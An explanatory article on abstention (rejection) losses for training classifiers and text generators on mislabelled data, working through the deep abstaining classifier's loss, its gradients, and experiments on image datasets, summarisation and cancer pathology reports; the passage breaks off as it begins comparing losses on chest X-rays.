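# Abstention and rejection losses for training on noisy labels, in classifiers and text generators

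## What is label noise, and why do models learn it?

An abstention loss, which some papers call a rejection loss, is a way to train a model on data that contain wrong labels. Ordinary training pushes the model towards every label, right or wrong. An abstention loss adds an extra output, and any probability the model places on it counts as declining to learn from the example and incurs a penalty. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) built such a loss for image classifiers in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, and later work adapted it to models that write text.

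Label noise means training labels that are wrong or that the input does not support. It is common even in standard benchmarks. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) points out that the image datasets CIFAR, ImageNet and MS-COCO all contain label errors. Some come from human mistakes or automatic labelling, and others from ambiguous inputs. Much of the noise is due to the size of the datasets. ImageNet already held more than 14 million hand-annotated images in 2019, and getting that many labels cheaply requires hiring crowd workers or collecting tags from the web. Both methods introduce errors, and the proportion of errors in web tags is often large.

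### Softmax and the log loss

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and computes a score for each of its K classes. The scores can be any numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the score of class k. The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, so raising the probability of one class lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount. An abstention loss adds an extra output, whose probability is included in this sum.

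Training also needs a number for how badly the model did on an example. The usual choice is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, measured in nats. A label with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, one with probability 0.5 gives 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 gives 4.6. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

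Training then changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, gives that direction. The slope with respect to the label's score is p − 1, where p is the model's probability for the label, so each example acts to raise its label's score in proportion to 1 − p.

Suppose nine of the ten photographs in a batch have correct labels, and the model already gives each of those labels probability 0.99. Each has a loss of 0.01 nats and a gradient of magnitude 0.01 with respect to its label's logit. The tenth photograph shows a cat but is labeled "dog", and the model gives that label probability 0.01. Its loss is 4.6 nats and its gradient has magnitude 0.99. This one example supplies 98% of the batch's loss, and its gradient is eleven times as large as the other nine combined.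 The effect on the parameters also depends on the inputs, but the imbalance is of this order. The magnitude of this gradient can never exceed 1, so the wrong label dominates because the gradients from correct examples become very small once the model fits them. As the model improves, a larger share of the remaining gradient comes from wrong labels.

### Slips and systematic errors

Suppose a volunteer sorts thousands of photographs of garden birds by species. Occasionally she puts a robin in the folder for wrens by accident. These errors are unstructured noise, because they occur at random and nothing in the photograph predicts them. She also guesses the species when a photograph taken at dusk is too dark for her to tell. Her wrong guesses are structured noise, because they correlate with a visible feature of the input, the darkness of the picture.

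Label noise can be written as the probability P(ỹ | x, y) that the recorded label is ỹ when the input is x and the true label is y. For unstructured noise, this probability does not depend on x. Thulasidasan and colleagues give more realistic examples of structured noise, such as an automatic tagger that is unreliable on degraded images, or annotators who lack the expertise for certain classes. A model can learn to recognise dark photographs if those are the ones often mislabelled, but it cannot recognise an annotator's slip of the finger from the photograph alone, because the slip shows only when one compares the photograph with its label.

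### Patterns first, exceptions later

Large networks have enough capacity to memorize wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, training accuracy still reached 95.2%. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

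Training methods can make use of the order in which a network learns patterns and memorises examples. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data) from 100 different random starts. On real data, the network consistently got the same examples right and the same ones wrong. When the labels or inputs were random, examples differed much less in difficulty. They interpret this to mean that easy examples follow simple patterns, which the network learns within the first pass, before it starts memorising.

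Simple arithmetic shows why we would expect this. Suppose 100 photographs of cats include 90 labelled "cat" and 10 labelled "dog", and a model starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5. The features that the photographs share are pulled towards "cat" with strength 90 × 0.5 = 45 and towards "dog" with strength 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the model quickly learns the common pattern. Once the probability of "cat" has risen to q, the pulls are 90 × (1 − q) and 10 × q, which balance at q = 0.9. After that, the common pattern cannot lower the loss any further. The ten wrong labels now pull with strength 0.9 each, and the model can fit them only by using incidental details of the individual photographs, such as a shadow or the corner of a sofa. Each detail occurs only once, so it takes longer to learn.

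*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a two-layer network with two classes. Each input consists of a patch that indicates the class and a patch of random noise, and fewer than half of the labels are flipped. By the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. A loss threshold of ln 2 (0.69 nats) then perfectly separates the correctly labelled examples from the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the network fits a constant share of the wrong labels using the noise patches, and its test error no longer vanishes. The proof covers only random flips.

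Recent measurements of real training come close to the theory. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network for 200 epochs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after giving some of the images random wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation set in around epochs 10 to 12, and by the end the network reproduced 96 to 98% of the wrong labels.

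| Share of wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | AUROC of the loss, first 10 epochs | AUROC of the loss, first 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 0.997 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 0.977 | 0.722 |

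The AUROC in the last two columns is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. A value of 0.5 is chance. Over the first ten epochs, the loss on the given label separates the two groups almost perfectly. Averaged over fifty epochs, with memorisation well under way, it separates them less well, and much less well at 80% noise. High loss is therefore evidence that a label is wrong, but this evidence weakens as training continues. Many methods use this "small-loss" heuristic, which treats low-loss examples as probably correct. As Pickler and colleagues describe, one can then delete the suspect examples, keep their inputs without the labels, or relabel them.

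Networks usually fit true labels before false ones, but not always. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the reverse when they computed every update from the whole training set instead of from small batches. Their networks learned addition modulo 113 from partly false sums, and at the start of training they fitted the false answers somewhat faster than the true ones. The same thing happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. Liu and Lu attribute this to the larger gradient per example that a wrong label can produce. This is the same imbalance as in the batch of ten photographs, but here it is present from the start of training.

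Structured noise is a more practical worry because it can be a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes also tried noise that moves a label to the next digit, so a mislabelled 3 always becomes a 4. With 40% of labels wrong, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled images their wrong label after one epoch, against 0.8% under random noise at the same rate. A network that did not distinguish mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones of the same class would produce almost all of that 21%. The network had begun to learn the error as a rule. Early loss is therefore likely to be a weaker guide to which labels are wrong under structured noise.

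### A language model is a classifier at every position

A language model is also a classifier, with a very large number of classes. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary. The label is the token that comes next in the training text, so every position in the text is a training example. The log loss of a sentence is the sum of the losses of its tokens.

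In tasks such as summarisation, the training text is a reference, a target that a person wrote for a given source. A noisy reference contains errors or claims that its source does not support. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, give an example from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write news headlines. The source reports that Microsoft is unveiling its first new operating system for personal computers in five years. The headline reads "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday", but the source does not mention a day of the week. If each word in the headline is treated as a classification label, most of its labels are sound, but the last one is wrong. Similarly, a reference with an invented figure has a few mislabelled tokens in an otherwise usable text.

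If each word is one token, and the model gives each of the first eight words probability 0.5 and "Thursday" 0.01, then the eight words together add 5.5 nats to the loss. "Thursday" alone adds 4.6, nearly half of the total. The model can reduce that loss by memorising this headline, or by making weekdays more likely at the end of headlines in general. The second way leads to hallucination, generated content that the source text does not support. Kang and Hashimoto likewise argue that a model that gives "Thursday" a high probability here must also invent dates frequently elsewhere.

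Of 300 Gigaword headlines classified by hand, 35% required facts that were not in the source. Those headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that followed from the source, so high loss is some evidence of a bad label in text as well.

The clearest evidence that language models also learn the pattern before the exceptions comes from arithmetic. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with a false sum, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the model predicted the correct first token of the answer for nearly all of the falsely labelled additions, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the false tokens, and by the end of training it had memorised them almost completely. Even then, the correct token could still be read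 from an intermediate layer for about half of the falsely labelled additions.

That is encouraging for any method that relies on early loss, but these false sums are unstructured noise, while invented weekdays probably have some structure. News headlines often mention a day, so a model may learn this pattern early, as the MNIST network did with the shifted digits.

### Declining to answer and declining to learn

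"Abstention" has an older and more familiar meaning in machine learning, which is declining to answer at test time. For example, a classifier that reads X-rays may hand a doubtful image to a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. Chow's rule of 1970 is the classic statement of when to abstain. Usually, one trains the classifier in the ordinary way, then sets a confidence threshold below which it gives no answer. By then the model has already learned from any wrong labels in its training data.

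The subject here is abstention during training, which means declining to learn from an example. Given a labeled training X-ray, for instance, the model fits the label only partly or not at all. The classifier of Thulasidasan and colleagues abstains during training and can use the same output to abstain at test time.

Methods that avoid learning from suspect examples either discard them or let the model abstain. Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation discards the fraction of examples with the highest loss. The deep abstaining classifier (DAC) of 2019 lets the model shift probability to an extra class, with a penalty for doing so. An example's loss depends on its label, but the model computes the extra output from the input alone, so in principle that output can respond to a visible warning sign, such as a photograph being dark. Discarding requires no change to the model, so an abstention loss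 is worth using only if it works better.

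## How does an extra output let a classifier ignore a bad label?

A classifier can learn to use an extra softmax output for abstaining only if the loss is sometimes lower when it abstains than when it fits the label. Suppose a ten-class classifier gets an eleventh output but still trains on the ordinary log loss. No training example has "abstain" as its label, so any probability on the eleventh output is taken from the real classes and only raises the loss. Training would soon push that probability towards zero. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, describe the abstention class as a kind of "none of the above" with no examples of its own.

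### The two terms of the loss

Let r be the abstention probability, which is the probability on the extra output, and let p be the probability of the label. The ordinary classes share the remaining 1 − r, and the label's share of that remainder is s = p/(1 − r). The renormalised loss is the log loss of this share:

ℓ = log(1/s) = log((1 − r)/p)

Dividing by 1 − r removes the effect of the extra output, so s is the probability that the same scores would give the label without that output. This means ℓ measures how improbable the label is under the model, however much the model abstains.

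Thulasidasan and colleagues define the loss of the deep abstaining classifier as

L = (1 − r)·ℓ + α·log(1/(1 − r))

The first term is the renormalised loss ℓ, reduced in proportion to the abstention r, so at r = 0.5 only half of ℓ counts. The second term adds a loss for abstaining, scaled by the abstention penalty α. It is zero at r = 0, 0.69α at r = 0.5 and 4.6α at r = 0.99, and it grows without limit as r approaches one.

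Suppose a model gives the label "dog" a renormalised probability of 0.01 on the mislabelled photograph of a cat, and α = 1. Without abstention, the loss is 4.6 nats. It falls to 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0 at r = 0.5 and 0.5 + 2.3 = 2.8 at r = 0.9, then rises to 4.65 at r = 0.99, where almost all of it is the abstention penalty. The model therefore minimises its loss on this photograph by abstaining heavily, but not completely. For a label with renormalised probability 0.9, abstaining only raises the loss, from 0.1 without abstention to about 0.75 at r = 0.5.

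If the penalty α is very large, even a little abstention adds more to the loss than it could remove. The model learns to keep r at zero, and the formula becomes the ordinary log loss. If α is close to zero, abstaining adds almost nothing to the loss, so the model can bring its loss to nearly zero by setting r close to one on every example. It then learns nothing about the real classes, because their probabilities no longer affect the loss.

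### When abstention rises

Training changes the scores, and the probabilities follow. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the abstention class is

r·(α − (1 − r)·ℓ)

Gradient descent raises a score when its slope is negative, so abstention on an example rises as long as

α < (1 − r)·ℓ

The right-hand side is the part of the renormalised loss that remains after abstention, and Thulasidasan and colleagues use it as the threshold for α. For the mislabelled cat with α = 1, this threshold is 2.3 at r = 0.5, so abstention rises, and 0.46 at r = 0.9, so abstention falls. If ℓ did not change, r would settle between 0.5 and 0.9.

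At the start of training, this condition does not separate good labels from bad ones. With ten classes and all eleven scores equal, r is 1/11 and ℓ is log 10, or 2.3, for every example. The threshold is then 2.1, so with α = 1 the model would begin to abstain on everything. In the dissertation *Deep Learning with Abstention*, which extends the original paper, Thulasidasan (2020) first trains for some epochs with the ordinary log loss, with the stated purpose of speeding up learning. The delay also gives the network time to learn the common patterns, after which most correct labels have a low ℓ and most wrong ones still have a high ℓ.

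The factor r in the slope also makes abstention slow to start. If r is 0.001 for the mislabelled cat, the slope for the abstention score is about −0.004, while the slope for the label's score is about −0.99. The model therefore fits the wrong label almost as fast as it would under the log loss. If it memorises the label before abstention has grown, ℓ drops below α and abstaining no longer reduces the loss.

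### The label's score keeps rising

Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that a model keeps learning an example's label even when it abstains on that example. They show in Lemma 1 that, for any α of zero or more, the slope of the loss with respect to the label's score is never positive. Gradient descent therefore never pushes this score down, however much the model abstains.

The reason is easiest to see if we write the upward pull on the label's score in terms of s:

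pull = (1 − r)(1 − s) − r·s·((1 − r)·ℓ − α)

The first part is the ordinary pull, 1 − s, scaled down by the abstention. The second part is there because all the outputs share one softmax. Raising the label's score takes some probability away from the abstention class, and this is a disadvantage whenever the model would gain by abstaining more. The proof shows that this disadvantage never outweighs the first part. It rests on the inequality log(1 + x) ≤ x, from which it follows that s·ℓ is at most 1 − s. Putting this into the formula gives

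pull ≥ (1 − r)²(1 − s) + α·r·s

and neither term on the right can be negative. For the mislabelled cat at r = 0.5 and α = 1, the pull is 0.49, about half of what it would be under the log loss.

The lemma matters because a high loss is ambiguous. The photograph may have a wrong label, or it may show a cat in an odd pose that the network has not yet learned to recognise. Thulasidasan points out that the loss generally cannot distinguish the two. If abstention stopped the learning, a model that abstained early on a hard but correctly labelled example could never return to learning from it. Because the label's score keeps rising while the model abstains, ℓ can fall until abstaining no longer lowers the total loss, and the example then counts in full again.

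The same guarantee applies to wrong labels, because "true class" in the proofs means the class of the given label, whether or not it is correct. Training therefore also keeps pushing up the score for "dog", and given enough time the network may learn that label. For the same reason, a fixed α is unstable over a long training run. Thulasidasan and colleagues show in a second lemma that the network ends up abstaining on either none or all of the examples.

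The lemma also doesn't cover the other classes. Thulasidasan gives a case in which the label has probability 0.001, another class has 0.01, r is 0.9 and α is 2. Both scores rise, but the other class's score rises faster, because the loss has a slope of −0.129 with respect to that score and −0.113 with respect to the label's. Here r is far above the level that the penalty justifies. As the model abstains less, probability returns to all the ordinary classes, and those with more probability gain more. This rarely happened in the dissertation's experiments.

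A stronger pull towards the label may sometimes work better. *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (Barnes and Barnes, 2021) proposes a variant of the DAC loss called the NotWrong loss, which takes the log of the chance that the prediction is not wrong instead of the log of the chance that it is correct. Both losses improved accuracy over an ordinary network, and the NotWrong loss did better than the DAC loss on the problems they tried. Barnes and Barnes think this is because it places more emphasis on learning the correct answer. That helps only where the labels are mostly right, because with many wrong labels a stronger pull would also make the network memorise them faster.

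### The best abstention probability for one example

How much should the model abstain on a given example? Suppose that ℓ is fixed and r can take any value from zero up to one. The slope of the loss with respect to r is

α/(1 − r) − ℓ

If ℓ is at most α, this is never negative, so the best choice is r = 0. If ℓ is larger than α, the slope is negative at first and reaches zero at 1 − r = α/ℓ. The slope only increases with r, so this point is the minimum:

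r = 0 if ℓ ≤ α, and r = 1 − α/ℓ if ℓ > α

Putting the second value back into the loss gives α from the first term and α·log(ℓ/α) from the second, so for ℓ > α

L = α·(1 + log(ℓ/α))

The slope of this expression with respect to ℓ is α/ℓ, so at the best r the example's gradient is its ordinary gradient multiplied by α/ℓ. The second part of the formula for the pull is zero at this point, which leaves (1 − r)(1 − s).

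In terms of probability, the threshold ℓ = α means that abstaining lowers the loss only if the label's renormalised probability is below e^(−α). This is 0.37 for α = 1, the value used in the table.

| Renormalised probability of the label | ℓ | Best r | DAC loss | Gradient weight | Pull under log loss | Pull under DAC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
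| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.89 | 3.2 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The mislabelled cat is in the fourth row. Its loss falls from 4.6 to 2.5, and its pull falls to just over a fifth of what it was. Under the log loss, the pull keeps growing as a label becomes less plausible, whereas under the DAC loss it peaks at 0.63, for labels at the threshold, and then declines without ever reaching zero.

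This softening may not be enough. In the earlier batch of ten photographs, the nine correct labels had a combined pull of 0.09, against 0.99 for the wrong one. With α = 1, the pull of the correct labels is unchanged and that of the wrong one drops to about 0.21, which is still more than twice the other nine combined.

A lower α would help here. With α = 0.1, the wrong label's pull falls to 0.02, less than a quarter of the combined pull of the nine correct ones. But the threshold would then rise to a probability of 0.90, so the model would also abstain on many correct labels it is still learning. A correct label at 0.5 would get r = 0.86 and lose six sevenths of its pull. The penalty has to suit the stage of training, which is why Thulasidasan and colleagues raise it as training goes on.

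The formula also explains why Dhaubhadel and colleagues warn that α is a penalty and not an abstention rate. The same α gives different rates on different subsets of the data. Suppose α is 1, a tenth of the labels have ℓ = 4.6, and the rest are below the threshold. If the model reached the best r on each example, the average abstention probability would be 8%. With three tenths of the labels at 4.6, the average would be 23%.

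### Between the log loss and discarding

Statisticians have long used losses that give less weight to outliers, and the DAC loss with the best r is one of them. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) shows that two ways of writing such a loss are equivalent under certain conditions. The first passes each example's ordinary loss ℓ through a function that flattens out as ℓ grows, and the conditions apply to this function. The second multiplies ℓ by a weight between zero and one and adds a penalty for lowering the weight. The best weight is the function's slope at ℓ. In the DAC loss, the weight is 1 − r and the penalty is α·log(1/(1 − r)), so the function equals ℓ until ℓ reaches α and then grows logarithmically.

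One of the functions that Talak and colleagues list, the Cauchy–Lorentzian kernel, c·log(1 + ℓ/c), also grows logarithmically. With c = 1 it gives the mislabelled cat a weight of 0.18, close to the DAC's 0.22. But it has no threshold, so it also reduces the weight of a label with probability 0.9, to about 0.90. The truncated kernel is flat above its threshold, so it gives examples with a higher loss a weight of zero, which effectively discards them. The DAC loss lies between the log loss and truncation, because it is identical to the log loss below α and reduces an example's influence gradually above it.

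Other losses can suppress suspect labels more strongly than the DAC does. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) tracks the gradients of correct and corrupted labels on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, after corrupting 40% of the labels. One of the paper's own losses brings nearly all the corrupted labels' gradients to zero, and another mostly reverses them, so that training moves away from those labels. Lemma 1 rules out both outcomes for the DAC as long as r stays below one. The DAC is therefore somewhat less protected against wrong labels, but it may still learn from hard examples whose labels are correct.

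The derivation of the best r does not depend on ℓ being a log loss, so one can combine abstention with other losses. *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues, 2026) does this with three losses for labelling individual pixels of surgical images. One is generalised cross-entropy, (1 − s^q)/q, which is less sensitive to wrong labels than the log loss because it cannot exceed 1/q. With q = 0.7, the maximum is about 1.43, so under the DAC's penalty a model would have no reason to abstain on any example once α reached that value. A value of α that works well with the log loss, which has no maximum, may therefore stop the model abstaining at all with another loss.

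### The abstention probability depends on the input alone

The best value of r, 1 − α/ℓ, depends on the label through ℓ. But the network computes r from the input alone, so it cannot set r to this value directly for each example. The gradient pushes r towards the best value, but the network can match it only as far as the input contains information about it.

In the bird photograph example, each dark picture with an implausible label pushes the abstention score r up, and the network can learn to abstain on dark photographs in general. To abstain on the volunteer's slips, it would have to memorise each one, and a nearly identical photograph with the right label would get nearly the same r. When similar inputs have different labels, r has to be a compromise between the values that would suit each label.

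After training, the network can also abstain on new inputs, which have no labels. Dhaubhadel and colleagues' model for classifying cancer pathology reports abstains on 79% of them when the task is to identify the tumour's tissue type, and is 97% accurate on the rest. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to text in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*. Their model computes an abstention probability at every position using only the source article and the preceding words, so they can use this probability during generation to steer the model away from summaries that are likely to contain unsupported claims.

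A rule that discards high-loss examples needs a label to compute the loss, so it cannot be used on unlabeled inputs. If the abstention probability r could take its best value on every training example, the DAC loss would depend only on the ordinary loss, and abstaining would be a gentler form of discarding. Any further advantage must come from what the network learns about the inputs on which it abstains.

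## What do abstaining classifiers do with mislabelled data in experiments?

In the first experiments with the DAC, Thulasidasan and colleagues added the label noise themselves, so they knew exactly which labels were wrong. To test structured noise, they smudged 10% of the images in STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, and gave random labels to only the smudged images. After training, the DAC abstained on the smudged images and almost nothing else.

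The loss makes it easy for the network to learn to abstain on smudged images, even though nothing in the data marked the smudge as a warning. Every label is equally common among the smudged images, so a network that has not memorised them can do no better than give each class a share of 0.1, for an average renormalised loss of log 10, or 2.3 nats. On the other images the average can fall close to zero. Since r depends only on the input, the best r depends on the average ℓ over images that the network treats alike. With any α between the two averages, abstaining therefore reduces the loss on smudged images and increases it on the rest. With α = 1, the best r for a smudged image is 0.57, which makes abstention by far the most probable output.

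The DAC abstains on a smudged image of a truck even though the truck may still be easy to recognise, because it has learned which images have unreliable labels rather than which are hard to classify.

In a second experiment, Thulasidasan and colleagues randomised the labels of all the monkey images, so the monkey itself was the sign that a label was unreliable. The DAC then abstained on about 80% of monkey images. It must have learned to recognise monkeys to do this, but the random labels gave it no way to connect those images with the word "monkey". It presumably misclassified most of the remaining fifth. Abstaining this way helps someone who wants to know which part of a dataset to relabel, but not someone who needs the classifier to identify monkeys.

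### Cleaning a training set

With unstructured noise, the input contains no information about which labels are wrong, so the abstention output cannot learn to pick them out. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. For every photograph, the best prediction gives the true class a share of 0.6 and each other class 0.044, and the average ℓ is 1.55 nats. The loss therefore favours abstaining on all photographs if α is below 1.55 and on none if it is above.

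Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore also used the DAC to clean the data. They trained it on the noisy data and kept the network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. They then ran this network over the training set, ignoring the abstention output, and removed each example whose given label differed from the network's most probable class. Finally, they trained a fresh network on the remaining examples.

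The abstention output can help only indirectly, by reducing the influence of implausible labels during training so that the network has memorised fewer of them by the best epoch. It doesn't choose which examples to remove. The procedure also assumes that the validation labels are clean, so in practice somebody has to check them.

The table shows test accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets for classifiers trained on randomly corrupted labels. The CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-34, a standard image network. The perfect cleaner is hypothetical and removes every wrong label and no correct ones.

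| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training on all the data | After DAC cleaning | After perfect cleaning | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 85.35% | 90.71% | 90.95% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 67.17% | 74.84% | 86.43% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 29.5% | 32.16% | 58.5% | 9% |

At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, the DAC works nearly as well as a perfect filter that removes exactly the mislabelled images. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise it hardly helps. It removed 87% of the data, and 33% of the labels it kept were still wrong. Out of every 1,000 training images, about 800 had wrong labels and 200 had correct ones. The DAC kept 130, of which about 43 were wrong and 87 correct. It therefore removed about 95% of the wrong labels, but also more than half of the correct ones. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a new network trained on the remaining data gets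 only about 44 correctly labelled images per class.

Other methods sometimes did better than the deep abstaining classifier (DAC). With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 at 80% label noise, the DAC reached 34.06% accuracy, while MentorNet, which uses a second network to weight each training example, reached 35.0%.

A more basic problem is that one can delete the examples whose labels differ from a network's predictions without using an abstention class. The table doesn't separate the benefit of abstaining from the benefit of deleting. It would need another column, with an ordinary network, stopped at its best validation epoch, as the filter. There is some reason to think such a filter would do well. In the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, an ordinary network stopped early still gave most mislabelled digits their true class, so this rule would have removed those digits. MNIST is a much easier dataset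 than CIFAR, though.

### Cancer pathology reports

US cancer registries collect pathology reports and record each tumour's attributes. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) applied the DAC to about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. A single network answers six questions about each report, with a separate abstention class for each question. The researchers wanted it to abstain on at most 50% of reports and be at least 95% accurate on the rest. When it could not meet both targets, they prioritised the abstention limit.

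The last column below, derived from the other figures, is the accuracy that the ordinary classifier would have had on the reports the DAC refused.

| Question (number of classes) | Ordinary classifier, all reports | DAC abstention rate | Ordinary classifier, reports the DAC answered | DAC, reports it answered | Ordinary classifier, reports the DAC refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site (70) | 91.98% | 24.46% | 98.75% | 98.80% | 71% |
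| Side of the body (7) | 91.34% | 43.94% | 98.36% | 98.45% | 82% |
| Tissue type (547) | 77.57% | 38.75% | 90.23% | 90.27% | 58% |
| Grade (9) | 76.71% | 24.09% | 83.21% | 83.35% | 56% |
| Subsite (314) | 65.11% | 20.41% | 73.92% | 73.72% | 31% |
| Behaviour (4) | 97.91% | 0% | 97.91% | 97.85% | – |

The DAC is good at identifying reports that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. When classifying site, it refused a quarter of the reports, and these contained 88% of the ordinary classifier's mistakes. But on the reports the DAC answered, the ordinary classifier was just as accurate. Abstaining during training did not make the network any better at classifying these reports, although one would hope for that from a remedy for label noise. Dhaubhadel and colleagues conclude that the abstention class is mainly useful for identifying confusing reports. Refusing also loses many correct answers, since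 the ordinary classifier would have been right about the site in 71% of the refused reports.

Much of what triggers abstention resembles the smudge. The registries assign one label to each tumour and apply it to every report on that tumour, whatever the report contains. The site label records where the cancer started, so a report on cancer cells in a lymph node may be labelled "breast". A mention of metastasis is therefore a visible sign that the site label may not match the text.

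To find such signs, Dhaubhadel and colleagues used LIME, a tool that masks random sets of words and measures how the prediction changes. They compared 320 breast cancer reports that the DAC classified correctly with 320 on which it abstained. The stem "metast" was about equally common in both groups, at 47% and 53%. In the abstained reports where it affected the prediction, it favoured abstention 71% of the time, but in the correctly classified reports it never favoured the correct class. Mentions of several organs also led to abstention. Lack of information cannot fully explain the abstentions, because 64% of the abstained reports contained the word "breast".

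The classifier kept most of its accuracy on reports from Utah and New Jersey, which it had not trained on. When predicting site, it abstained on 28.9% of these reports and was right on 98.05% of the rest.

The later study by Dhaubhadel and colleagues, which used 1.04 million reports and had no question about grade, shows how much a classifier may have to abstain to meet a stricter accuracy standard. The registries' programme requires 97% accuracy, so this time the training aimed only at accuracy, with no limit on abstention. The classifier reached the target on every question. It abstained on 18% of reports for site and 21% for side of the body, but on 72% for subsite and 79% for tissue type. It answered all five questions for only 13% of reports.

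Whole classes disappeared from the DAC's answers, as the monkeys had. It never answered "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma", although the data included 9,258 breast cancer reports with that label. For adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer in the data, the ordinary classifier found 93.5% of cases, and 76% of its adenocarcinoma answers were correct. The DAC's adenocarcinoma answers were correct 98% of the time, but it found only 12% of the cases.

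Dhaubhadel and colleagues trace errors to reports with too little information or conflicting evidence and to overlapping classes, as well as to wrong labels. Adenocarcinoma, for instance, is a kind of non-small cell carcinoma, but the classifier treats the two as unrelated, and registrars choose between them partly on clinical information that isn't in the report. Abstention doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, and they need different remedies. Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, dropping reports with noisy labels from the training set, but they have not yet shown that this would improve the classifier.

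### Turning mistakes into a class

The figures for the pathology reports don't show whether a confidence threshold on the ordinary classifier would have picked out the confusing reports just as well. *Tolerant Machine Learning for Deficient Training Data* (Denham, 2022) gives a small example in which such a threshold fails badly.

Each point in the example has two coordinates between 0 and 1. The first determines the true class, which changes at 0.5. The second, x₂, determines the noise. Each point gets a random label with probability x₂, so its label is wrong with probability x₂/2. Overall, 25% of labels are wrong. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, learns the boundary at 0.5 and is least confident close to it. If it abstains on the 40% of points with the lowest confidence, it drops a vertical band around the boundary. The noise doesn't depend on the first coordinate, so the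 error on the remaining points is still 25%. Abstaining on the 40% with the highest x₂ would reduce it to 15%.

Denham's remedy, null-labelling, works with any classifier and needs no special loss. It first trains the classifier with cross-validation, so that each training example gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it. It then relabels every misclassified example "null" and retrains the classifier with null as an extra class. Further rounds can add more null labels. After three rounds in the example, logistic regression abstains mostly on points with high x₂.

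Like the DAC's cleaning procedure, null-labelling uses disagreement between prediction and label, but it keeps the example as one to refuse instead of deleting it. The abstention class therefore has its own training data, which it lacks in the DAC. Under Denham's rule a null label is permanent, so a hard but correctly labelled example that the classifier gets wrong once cannot return to its class, although it can under the DAC loss.

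In *Null-Labelling*, Denham, Pears and Naeem report that their method gives a significantly better trade-off between errors and refusals than confidence thresholds do. The advantage probably depends on the classifier. Denham uses logistic regression to compare the two methods, and notes that a sufficiently powerful classifier may learn the noisy regions anyway, so a confidence threshold can be good enough. For example, a deep network trained on the smudged images with the ordinary log loss would ideally give every class a probability of 0.1 whenever an image had a smudge, and a threshold would reject those images.

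### How the DAC compares with other losses

Two later studies from Bonn, which share some authors, test the DAC against other losses on medical images. In *Informed Deep Abstaining Classifier*, Schneider, Nowak and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, after flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a network scores a diseased patient's image higher than a healthy patient's.

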